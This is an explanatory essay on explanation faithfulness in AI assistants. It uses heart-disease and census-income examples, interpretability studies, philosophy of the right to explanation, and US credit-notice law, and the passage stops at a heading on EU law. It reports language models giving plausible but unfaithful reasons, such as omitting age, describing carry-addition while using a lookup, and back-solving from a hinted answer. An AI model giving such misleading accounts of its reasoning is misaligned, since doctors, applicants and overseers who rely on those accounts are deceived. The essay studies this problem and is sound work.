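# Should an AI decline to act when it cannot give a faithful reason for its recommendation?

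## What a faithful reason is, and what an assistant can do without one

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, based on a vast number of examples. Assistants that run on these models now help people read medical records, assess loan applications and choose between courses of action, and they usually give a reason with each recommendation. A model can reach a recommendation one way and describe another, even when the reason reads like a person's account of how they made a decision. Researchers call a reason faithful when it correctly reports what drove the recommendation. Stated reasons are often unfaithful, at rates that vary considerably with the model and the test. Anyone who deploys an assistant where mistakes could do serious harm therefore has to decide what it should do when it cannot give a faithful reason, and declining to recommend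 anything is one of several options.

### The heart-disease example

Suppose a clinic asks an assistant whether a man has heart disease. He is between 40 and 50, his chest pain is not the kind that typically comes from the heart, his cholesterol and blood pressure are normal, and one segment of his heart tracing is flat. The assistant answers no. The clinic then enters the record of a second man, which is identical except that he is over 60, and the assistant answers yes. The assistant's explanation for the second answer focuses on the flat segment, which can be a sign of poor blood supply to the heart, and doesn't mention the man's age.

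The pair of patients comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which shows two patients who differ only in age to illustrate what a faithful explanation would have to mention. This report adds the assumption that the explanation doesn't mention age. In the one heart-disease transcript the paper prints, the model does mention the patient's age but leaves it off its list of the most important factors.

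Such omissions do occur in practice. The same researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. For a white, never-married woman in an executive job, the model answered yes and gave her occupation as the dominant factor. For a Black, divorced woman with an otherwise identical record, it answered no. The explanation of the first answer had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both attributes changed at once, we can't tell which of them mattered. The difference could also be chance, since a model may answer the same question differently on a second run. In the heart-disease example, we assume that the clinic has repeated both questions many times and seen the same difference each time, so that age does affect the answer.

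### Faithful, plausible and sound

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the definitions that much later work uses. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. The account of the second man's flat segment is plausible, since a doctor could well accept it, but unfaithful, because the younger man had the same flat segment and got the opposite answer.

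Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason the judge believes the model actually used. They write that a plausible but unfaithful reason may be the worst outcome in this case, since the judge's belief in it has legal consequences.

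Whether a reason is medically sound is a question for cardiology. *Great debate* (Andreotti, Thiele and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, recommended by European guidelines from 2024, that estimates the probability of obstructed heart arteries from age, sex, symptoms and five clinical risk factors. So an assistant that gives weight to age is doing what cardiologists do, and its fault in the example is not saying so. An assistant could also give a faithful reason that is medically terrible, such as correctly reporting that it answered yes because the last three patients in the conversation all had heart disease.

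Some definitions blur this line. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list four marks of a faithful chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Each step should affect the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the reasoning, the reasoning should disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound. They concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly. That seems right, and soundness is better treated separately. A truthful report of a bad inference is what a doctor needs to overrule the assistant, and it would be odd to call that report unfaithful.

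The heart-disease explanation fails on disclosure because it omits the patient's age. But a useful explanation also has to leave out what did not matter. Barez and colleagues require a model to state only the causally important factors and how they combine, not every internal calculation. If an assistant recited the patient's whole record as its reason, it would mention age along with a dozen details that made no difference, and the doctor could not tell which ones mattered. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) make this point in *The Probabilities Also Matter* against an earlier test that penalised only omissions, on which a model could get a perfect score by repeating its input word for word.

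Mayne and colleagues' practical version of the idea is that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at guessing the model's answers to similar cases. A doctor who believed the explanation about the flat segment would expect the assistant to answer yes for the younger man as well, and would be wrong. This criterion allows for degrees of faithfulness, since an explanation can improve the guesses a little or a lot. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out information about the computation behind it, so Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

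### How a model produces an answer and a reason

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its network performs a long series of numerical operations on the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The "yes" for the second patient is one such token. The operations that made it more likely than "no" do not appear on the screen.

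The model generates its reason token by token, as it does its answer, and the reason can come before or after the answer. A chain of thought comes before and can steer the answer, because each token the model writes becomes part of the text it processes next. A later explanation can't affect the answer, which is already fixed. The model is then continuing a conversation that contains the answer and calls for an explanation of it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore studies the pass that produces the decision separately from the pass that produces the explanation. Commercial assistants often produce both kinds of reason, and their users often see only a summary of the chain of thought, which is a further step removed from the computation.

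Neither this loop nor ordinary training compares the explanation with the computation. Developers first train a model to predict text that people wrote, then to follow instructions and give responses that score well. A grader can check a diagnosis against the patient's real condition, but it cannot check the explanation against the model's decision process, because nobody can observe that process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing measures of faithfulness as proxies, each with its own assumptions, whose results can differ from task to task. Developers can still build a proxy into training. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out a method that rewards a model for mentioning an inserted detail if and only if the detail changed its decision. Without a reward of this kind, a model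 learns to write the kind of explanation that people write.

Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. One component resembled a lookup table for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and other components handled the addition itself. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one, as people explain addition, and did not mention the lookup.

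The explanation a human would give will often happen to be true of the model too. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* that when a problem has one natural solution and the model is competent, a plausible explanation may also be faithful, without the model reporting anything about itself. If so, faithfulness on easy, conventional cases is weak evidence of faithfulness on cases where the model reasons as no human would. For example, a model that had learned to diagnose from the same signs as a cardiologist would sound faithful until it relied on something else to diagnose a patient.

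There is also evidence that explanations contain more than imitation. Mayne and colleagues gave language models acting as observers either a model's own explanation or one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation helped the observers more in predicting its other answers. The advantage was small, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points on a scale where 100 means that explanations remove every wrong prediction, but it appeared in all five model families. Models seem to have some access to their own decision process, but nothing ensures that their explanations report it.

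### Causal and explanatory faithfulness

Siegel and colleagues named two standards of faithfulness in their 2024 paper. A reason has explanatory faithfulness if it accurately reflects how the model decided, whether the model wrote it before or after the answer. Causal faithfulness also requires that the written reasoning helped produce the answer, so the reasoning has to come first. If a model gives its diagnosis and then writes that the man's age decided it, that note could meet only the explanatory standard.

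Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning may not have produced the answer. In another experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation ending in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had started from the hint and worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

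Researchers usually test for dependence by editing or deleting steps of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Reasoning can pass this test and still omit something that influenced the answer. For example, the second patient's age might lead the assistant to write that his tracing looks worrying, and that sentence might then lead it to answer yes. Deleting the sentence would change the answer, so the dependence is real, but the account never mentions his age. Siegel and colleagues recommend measuring dependence and accuracy separately, partly because a model might come to use words differently from humans, and partly because stronger models may solve more problems without writing anything down. Explanatory faithfulness is the standard that matters for the doctor who must act on a recommendation, because she needs to know what the answer was based on. An accurate account is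 just as useful to her if the model wrote it after reaching the answer.

### Right and wrong answers

A faithful reason can accompany a wrong answer, and an unfaithful one a right answer. For the man over 60 the possibilities are these:

- Right answer, faithful reason: he has heart disease, and the assistant says that his age tipped its answer.
- Right answer, unfaithful reason: he has heart disease, and the assistant points to the flat segment.
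- Wrong answer, faithful reason: his heart is healthy, and the assistant says that his age tipped its answer.
- Wrong answer, unfaithful reason: his heart is healthy, and the assistant points to the flat segment.

When the answer is wrong but the reason is faithful, the doctor can see how much weight age carried and discount the verdict. When the answer is wrong and the reason is unfaithful, she may spend time re-examining a tracing that didn't affect the answer. When the answer is right but the reason is unfaithful, the problem tends to go unnoticed, though a careful reader can sometimes catch it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment and gets the right perimeter, which someone following the written steps would have got wrong.

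Wrong answers are common on questions like these. In January 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested models on heart-disease cases, using short descriptions that gave age only in broad bands. The models got between 48% and 61% of the cases right.

### Five responses

The instructions required those models to explain themselves and then choose one of two answers. In a driving dilemma from the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 objected that it was picking an option arbitrarily and "only to fulfill the requirement to choose". A clinic can write different instructions that let the assistant respond in five ways.

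The assistant can answer and give its reason, as it did for both men. It can answer without a reason, so that the doctor gets a "yes" but no false explanation. It can flag the recommendation by adding a warning about the answer or the stated reason, for instance that the explanation may omit factors that affected the result. It can defer, passing the case to a person or another system to decide. Or it can decline, withholding a recommendation because of doubt about the answer or its reason. Many papers call this abstaining.

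An assistant gives no verdict whether it defers or declines, but deferring passes the case to somebody else, while a bare "I can't assess this" leaves the doctor to work out the next step herself. In cardiology that step is often already established. Hirsch, Baur and colleagues (2026) explain in *2024 European Society of Cardiology guidelines* that the recommended estimate yields a graded likelihood, which guides the choice of further tests. An assistant that referred the second man for testing would fit into that sequence more easily than one that pronounced him ill or well.

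Declining is also different from refusal, in which an assistant turns down a request because it judges the request disallowed or harmful. An assistant that will not help forge a prescription is refusing, and better data about the patient would not change its response. When an assistant declines to assess the man over 60, the question itself is acceptable, and the assistant might be able to answer it with a clearer tracing. The two responses can look identical, especially when both are short apologies. A clinic that counts them together cannot tell whether its assistant is too strict about what people may ask or too unsure of its answers.

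Selective prediction methods let a model answer some cases and decline the rest. Two measures of their performance are coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. Declining more often lowers coverage, but it lowers selective risk only if the system picks out the cases it would have got wrong. Both measures ignore the stated reason. If the second man does have heart disease, the assistant's "yes" counts as a success whether or not the flat segment was its real reason.

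## Deciding whether a recommendation needs a true reason

In the heart-disease example, the AI gives the clinic an answer based on the man's age but explains it by pointing to a flat segment in his tracing. How much this matters depends on what the doctor, the patient or the hospital wants the explanation for. Some purposes need only a sound reason, meaning one that supports the answer, whether or not it produced the answer. For other purposes, a sound but unfaithful reason is useless or worse than no reason.

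### What people use a reason for

People most often use a reason to check the answer. A reader can go through an assistant's mathematical proof line by line, and a valid proof establishes the theorem even if the model guessed the result and built the proof afterwards. A doctor can likewise look up a quotation from a treatment guideline. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) makes a related distinction between outputs that people can and can't verify independently of the model.

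The flat segment falls in between. The doctor can confirm from the tracing that the segment is flat, but a flat segment does not prove heart disease, and the younger man had one too. She still relies on the assistant's judgement that the sign is decisive. Suppose she has already estimated the man's risk from his age, sex and symptoms, and then treats the assistant's "yes" as a second opinion on the tracing. She will raise her estimate, even though the assistant was responding to his age, which she had already counted. An unfaithful reason is good enough for checking an answer when it establishes the answer by itself, but when it is only one piece of evidence, even a careful reader may count the same fact twice.

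People also use reasons to contest decisions. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes an Australian government system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year and sent debt notices to those who seemed to have earned too much in some fortnight. Many claimants had seasonal work, so the system credited them with income in fortnights when they had earned nothing. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could get mistaken debts corrected without learning anything more about their own notices. If the notices had falsely given missing paperwork as the reason, claimants would have sent in the paperwork and still faced the debt. A false reason could help claimants only if the institution treated it as binding, so that anyone who refuted it won the case. Refuting an AI assistant's stated reason does not change whatever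 produced its answer.

When people are checking for bias, a sensible but unfaithful reason can be worse than no reason, because it may persuade them that they needn't look further. In the census example, the model explained its "yes" for a white woman by her executive job. An executive job is a good ground for expecting a high income, so the explanation would reassure a reader who wondered about race. But nothing in the record of a single case can confirm that race played no part in the process. Someone has to change the race and see whether the answer changes. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, recommends such comparisons for finding out whether an institution treats like cases alike, but cautions that models are good at inferring race from other details. Vredenburgh adds that unfairness is hard to detect in any single case and shows up better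 in statistics. So even a faithful reason is a weak tool for finding bias.

Someone who wants to know what to change may need facts about the world or about the system that judged him. The heart patient wants to lower his risk, and he can learn how from cardiology. He doesn't need to know what the assistant relied on, and he can't change his age anyway. A rejected loan applicant who wants to be approved next year needs to know what the lender bases its decision on. Vredenburgh points out that credit-scoring systems can differ in which financial ratio improves a score, so an applicant given a false explanation might spend the year improving a figure that the lender ignores.

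The last use is holding someone responsible. Suppose the man over 60 had an invasive test only because the assistant said yes, and he turns out to be healthy. The hospital wants to know who is responsible and what to repair. To establish who is responsible, Lazar asks for a record of the people who built, authorised and used the system. The assistant's explanation doesn't contain that record, whether or not it is true. But the repair depends on the true reason. Engineers who believed the explanation would look for a fault in how the assistant reads tracings and would not change how it handles age.

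### The case for requiring a true reason

One argument is that false reasons deceive. The doctor who reads the explanation believes that the assistant found the tracing worrying, which she would not believe if she knew how it reached its answer. She is misled whether or not the assistant can intend to mislead anyone. She may also pass the belief on to the patient, who then decides whether to have an invasive test. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch expect that doctors will be obliged to follow AI systems that outperform them, and see a conflict with patient-centred medicine when nobody can tell the patient what the verdict is based on. A false reason hides that conflict by making the patient feel informed.

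This argument counts against giving a false reason, but not against making the recommendation. If the assistant had answered "yes" and added that it could not say why, it would have deceived nobody. To conclude that it should have declined, we must also assume that somebody was entitled to a reason and that the recommendation should not go ahead without one.

Vredenburgh argues for such a premise for institutions that people cannot avoid. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a statistical model to rate its teachers and used the ratings in deciding whom to fire, and the fired teachers could find nobody to explain why. In her terms, they lacked informed self-advocacy, the ability to have a say in the rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. Employers, courts and welfare offices have authority over people and hold much of the information, so without explanations those people are at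 their mercy. She concludes that they have a right to explanation wherever the burden of providing one is tolerable. False explanations defeat the purpose, because people who act on them get no closer to their goals or fail to hold anyone to account. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* similarly argues that explanations constructed after an automated decision may be too inaccurate to help anyone identify or overturn an unfair decision.

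Lazar thinks the duty is owed mainly to the public. People who hold power over others need the authority to use it and must follow proper procedures, and a political community has to be able to tell whether they meet both requirements. He distinguishes an explanation, which reports how a decision came about, from a mere justification, which shows only that the decision was permissible. The public cannot tell from a justification whether officials followed the rules. A sound but unfaithful reason is a mere justification presented as an explanation. Lazar also wants procedures to protect people from decisions that are right only by accident, since someone whose case went well by luck has no assurance that the next one will.

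Neither philosopher asks for a faithful account of every decision, though. Vredenburgh wants institutions to disclose their rules in outline, with the reasons for them, and to provide experts, free of charge, to help people use that information. She thinks institutions usually don't need to disclose the motives behind a particular decision. Lazar thinks an institution can often meet its duty by explaining its decision system as a whole, without technical detail about a model's inner workings.

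A language model fits this scheme awkwardly because nobody wrote down the rule by which it weighs age against a tracing, whereas a benefits office has written rules. Outsiders have to infer the assistant's rule from its behaviour, and the obvious place to look is its stated reasons. If those are unfaithful, they misstate both the rule and the basis for the particular decision. Vredenburgh says that the right to explanation sometimes rules out systems that nobody can describe accurately in simple terms, namely when the stakes are high, when the decision imposes a harm or concerns an entitlement, and when people have no chance to learn how to comply. An assistant used for such a decision would have to decline.

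These arguments have little force while a doctor is consulting the assistant about the man over 60. The doctor isn't trying to comply with a rule, and he can challenge a diagnosis by running another test, whatever the assistant's reasons were. But suppose a public insurer uses the same assistant to decide who gets a scan. It turns down the younger man and tells him that his tracing did not warrant one, although an older man with an identical tracing got a scan. The younger man will dispute the reading of his tracing and lose, because he was turned down for his age.

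### The case for putting accuracy first

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never met the standard that critics of unexplained AI would impose. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. They relied on evidence that patients got better. Confidence in explanations has also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Buijsman (2026) reconstructs the argument in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* as saying that hospitals have a duty to prevent harm, and that a hospital that chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain will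 harm patients through missed diagnoses and needless tests.

The heart-disease example suits this argument because the clinic can check whether the assistant is right. Further tests show which patients have obstructed arteries, and the clinic can compare the results with the assistant's answers over hundreds of cases. If the assistant did better than the cardiologists, a clinic that ignored it because its explanations leave out age would miss sick men. However, London also wants hospitals to validate a system on the exact task before they rely on it. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on heart-disease cases. Unless they improved with fuller records, London's argument implies that the clinic should not use them for this task at all, however good their explanations were.

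The example of lithium doesn't excuse a false reason either. A psychiatrist who prescribes it can tell the patient that it works and that nobody is sure why. Similarly, the assistant could answer "yes" without giving a reason and report its measured accuracy.

Lazar replies that the medical case is unusual. Trials can measure whether a treatment works, and patients have good reason to trust their doctors, whose interests largely match their own. But when a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts that he will be arrested again, nobody can learn what he would have done if released. The agencies and companies that run such programs often have not earned much trust either. Lazar also does not think good results are enough to justify power, since people have reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator.

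Buijsman challenges the argument on its own terms, pointing out that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions by the people who use it. In one experiment he describes, participants judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive got 55.5% right unaided and 53.9% right with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they kept their own answer in 72% of their disagreements with it. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85%-accurate assistant did worse than those with a 75%-accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

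He infers that good explanations would help people judge when to follow the system, but he acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. Common kinds of explanation, such as scores for how much each feature counted, have improved people's decisions little, if at all. In a few studies, explanations designed to make the answer easier to check did reduce overreliance. Those results support giving people reasons they can check, but such reasons need not be faithful, as the example of the proof shows.

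Other critics doubt that the right to explanation can do what its defenders want. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that self-advocacy needs explanations that are true and independently checkable, and that demanding these makes decisions worse wherever nobody can list the criteria in advance. A cardiologist who could act only on grounds she could state and prove would have to ignore some of what experience had taught her. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still require a full explanation in some cases. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, thinks it may be impossible to get the explanations people want from automated systems and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

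This is persuasive for the clinic, since the patient came for the right diagnosis, but less so for the man the insurer turned away. Even if statistics showed that the insurer usually decides well, he would not know whether it had handled his case properly or what to dispute.

### How well people report their own reasons

Psychologists have long doubted that people can say what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed earlier research and ran a series of small experiments comparing what people said had influenced their responses with what actually had. In the best known, interviewers asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned its position, and when asked about position directly, nearly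 everyone denied that it had played a part. A survey of 378 people with four different nightgowns also found a preference for the right-hand end.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and were later asked, for example, to name a detergent. Learning "ocean-moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Those are good reasons for naming Tide, just as a flat segment is a good reason to suspect heart disease.

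Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from general theories about what causes what. An experiment with a passage from a John Updike novel supports this. Deleting a description of a baby's messy crib made no measurable difference to the passage's emotional impact on readers, but 86% of those who had read the description said it increased the impact. Students who had read the version without it predicted much the same effect, so the readers' reports about themselves were no better than an outsider's guess. On this account, people will still be right when the real influence is obvious and plausible. Siegel and colleagues suspect something similar of language models on conventional problems.

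In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason, but on some trials they used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the switches. In the rest they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature that only the face in their hand had. The researchers named this effect choice blindness. In their 2006 paper, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, they presented it as a way to continue the work of Nisbett and Wilson, which many researchers cited but nobody was pursuing experimentally. They compared the wording of the reasons for real and switched choices and found few differences.

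These results have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been one cause among several, so the reasons they gave could have been true but incomplete. Critics objected that the paper never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of a related experiment found that participants had some access to theirs. In choice blindness experiments, someone handed the wrong photograph has no true reason for choosing it, so an invented reason doesn't prove that people also invent reasons for choices they did make.

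*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment tests the wrong thing, because introspection concerns the process of deciding, and the position of the stockings is a cause that acts on that process from outside. This may defend introspection, but it would do little to help a shopkeeper who wanted to know what the choice depended on. The doctor is asking the same kind of question about the man's age.

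### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues used evidence that human decision-making is opaque to argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. People justify their actions by citing their beliefs and goals. A doctor says she ordered a scan because she suspected a blocked artery, and nobody asks her to explain what her neurons did. Zerilli and colleagues would accept the same kind of justification from a machine. In the clinic, if the assistant declines because it can't give a faithful reason, the patient may wait longer for a doctor who is also swayed by his age and also gives the tracing as the reason.

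Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard is justified in some situations, and discussed what this means for automated driving. Driving might be one of those situations. When a driver says that she mistook a pedestrian for a shadow, investigators learn something because they know how human eyesight fails at dusk. An engineer would learn little from the same statement by a car's software. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Knowing how people see would not have helped anyone predict that error.

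Lazar thinks the comparison with human self-knowledge misses the point. An institution's officials can report which procedure it followed, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar cases alike and who had the authority to decide, without any insight into their own motives. He asks the same of machines. A clinic could meet most of these demands with good records and repeated tests, even if its assistant's explanations were worthless.

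There are still grounds for trusting a machine's stated reason less than a doctor's, partly because one machine can affect far more people. Lazar notes that the company behind COMPAS, a program that informs decisions on pre-trial detention in the United States, can affect cases across dozens of jurisdictions by changing how the program defines fairness. Similarly, if a widely used medical assistant gives too much weight to age and its stated reason omits this, it misleads patients in every clinic that uses it, not just one doctor's patients.

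Machines are also easier to test. Vredenburgh holds that the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, because algorithms are easier to explain. She may be too optimistic about explanation techniques, given how little they have helped in the experiments that Buijsman reviews. But the clinic can submit the same record to a machine a hundred times, changing only the age, and it can't do that with a doctor, who would remember the case. This justifies asking for more evidence before believing a machine's reason, but the man whom the insurer turned away has the same claim to a reason whether a machine or a human official made the decision.

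### When the reason is part of what is owed

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of examples. London writes about diagnosis and treatment, where the patient is owed the best available answer and a reason mainly helps the doctor check it. The same is true of proofs and computer code. In such cases an unfaithful reason does harm only to the extent that it spoils the check, as when the doctor counts the man's age twice. Vredenburgh and Lazar write about firing, welfare and detention, where an institution applies its standards to people who cannot opt out. Those people are owed a reason along with the result. They are entitled to know how the institution reached the result, so a sound substitute, which shows that someone could defend it, is not enough.

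One way to decide whether a recommendation needs a true reason is to ask whether the person could object to a false one even if the recommendation were correct. A man with heart disease who gets the right treatment has little to complain about if the assistant wrongly said the diagnosis was based on his ECG. A teacher who did teach badly can still object if her school gave a false reason for dismissing her, because she never had the chance to answer the real charge. High stakes alone don't make a true reason necessary. A diagnosis may matter far more to someone than a small loan, but the lender is the one who owes a true explanation.

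Whether a recommendation needs a true reason depends more on how it is used than on the system, so the same assistant may need one in some cases and not in others. The doctor may treat its "yes" as a prompt to order more tests, while the insurer treats its "no" as a decision. Some medical decisions also need a true reason. A surgeon owes her patient her reason for operating, because he has to weigh it against what he cares about. Buijsman argues that people need to be able to explain the final decision, and that they can often do so without mentioning the opaque system that helped them. The surgeon might point to a scan that shows a narrowed artery, but the scan has to be what persuaded her. If she booked the operation because the assistant said yes and looked for support in the scan afterwards, her own reason is unfaithful too.

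## Checking what the law and developers' rules require

In the United States, a lender that denies a loan application must tell the applicant the actual reasons. If the lender relied on an AI assistant's recommendation and can't find out the reasons behind it, the lender can't lawfully send the required notice. Few other rules are this strict. European law on automated decisions is nearly as strict, while American rules on medical software address the question only indirectly. Anthropic's and OpenAI's guidelines for their models' behavior call for honesty, but they don't tell a model to withhold a recommendation because its stated reason may be false.

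### Credit denials in the United States

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to other grounds, including race and age, and added a right to reasons. Under *Scope of prohibition* in the U.S. Code, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Anyone subject to an "adverse action" is entitled to a statement of the specific reasons for it. Adverse actions include denying or revoking credit, changing the terms of existing credit and refusing to lend roughly the amount requested.

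The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules under the Act, sets out the details in Regulation B. Its *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to give the applicant the principal reasons for its decision. The lender can't just say that he fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. In its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the bureau adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if he wouldn't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

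This requirement is nearly the definition of a faithful reason. If a lender rejected a man because of his car but cited his income in the notice, the notice would be defective even if his income would have justified a denial. However, the lender doesn't have to give a full account of the decision. It need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The bureau also thinks that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help applicants.

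The commentary describes how a lender with a conventional scoring system, which adds up points for each item in the application, can pick those few reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each item with the average among people whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark, and reports the items with the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 5 points for length of residence, where those borderline applicants average 15, and 20 points for income, where they average 22. His shortfall is 10 points on residence and 2 on income, so the notice lists residence first. The lender may also compare him with all applicants, or use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

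A language model that reads an application as text awards no points, so the lender has nothing to subtract. The lender could ask the model for its reasons, but those may be false. It could also change one item in the application at a time and see whether the recommendation changes, which doesn't depend on the model's explanation. The commentary doesn't mention such tests, and a lender would have to persuade a regulator or a court that these tests identify the principal reasons well enough.

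When a person decides by judgement, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. When a lender combines scoring with judgement, the reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant failed. By the same logic, a lender that lets an AI assistant screen applications can't pass the rejected ones to a loan officer just to write a better reason. The notice must give the officer's own factors if she considers the application afresh and rejects it, but if she only signs off on the assistant's rejection, it must give the factors that led to the assistant's decision.

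The bureau explained what this meant for opaque models in two circulars, which are policy statements addressed to the authorities that enforce consumer law. In the first, CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), it said that the Act does not permit a lender to use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender could not defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own method. A footnote added that explanations generated after the decision only approximate the model, so lenders had to validate them, which the bureau thought might be impossible for less interpretable models. An assistant's explanation of its own earlier answer deserves at least as much caution.

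The second circular, CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), concerned the bureau's sample forms, which list common reasons for lenders to tick. A lender broke the law if it ticked the closest reason when that was not the true one. If an algorithm turned someone down because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender thought her profession indicated her future income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, since "purchasing history" was too vague. A language model asked to explain a denial can easily produce a similarly vague reason that sounds acceptable. The American Bankers Association complained that the bureau had not consulted the industry, but accepted that banks can't use the form's reasons when they are inaccurate.

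The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 guidance documents that it withdrew during a wider review, and SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The Act and Regulation B still require specific and accurate reasons. The circulars never imposed legal requirements on lenders by themselves, as the bureau acknowledged in the 2023 circular.

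Lenders no longer have an official statement that an unexplainable model is no excuse, or an official warning to validate explanations. A lender can now more easily argue that an approximate explanation is accurate enough. An applicant's lawyer can respond by citing the text of the Act and the regulation, and NCLC (2025), a guide from the National Consumer Law Center, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

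Liput (2026) reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the bureau restated the duty in May 2026 in a "Circular 2026-03". This may be a mistake, because the number and contents closely resemble those of Circular 2022-03. A lender should find the document on the bureau's site before citing it.

The bureau changed Regulation B itself in 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* describes a rule that took effect on July 21 and leaves the provisions on adverse action notices unchanged. Its largest change concerns disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral affects a protected group more harshly. The bureau now holds that the Act doesn't cover disparate impact, so a claim under the regulation needs proof of intentional discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court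 to strike down the rule. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit on October 29.

The duty to give reasons doesn't depend on who wins these cases, but applicants may rely on it more because the new rule makes statistical evidence of bias less useful under the federal Act. NCLC notes that courts could still reject the bureau's reading, and that mortgage applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

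A lender has to give reasons only for adverse actions, so it can accept a recommendation to approve a loan in full without knowing what drove it. When the assistant leans towards denial and has no faithful reason, it can decline to act, but the lender still owes the applicant a decision within 30 days. The lender also can't call the application incomplete to delay the decision, because the commentary rules out that reason when the lender has enough information to decide. Someone has to take over the case and decide it for reasons they can report.

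The true reason for a recommendation can also be unlawful. The Act lets a statistically sound scoring system consider age but forbids it to count an elderly applicant's age against him. If an assistant had done so, an accurate notice would satisfy the duty to explain and also give the applicant evidence for a discrimination claim.

### Automated decisions in the European Union

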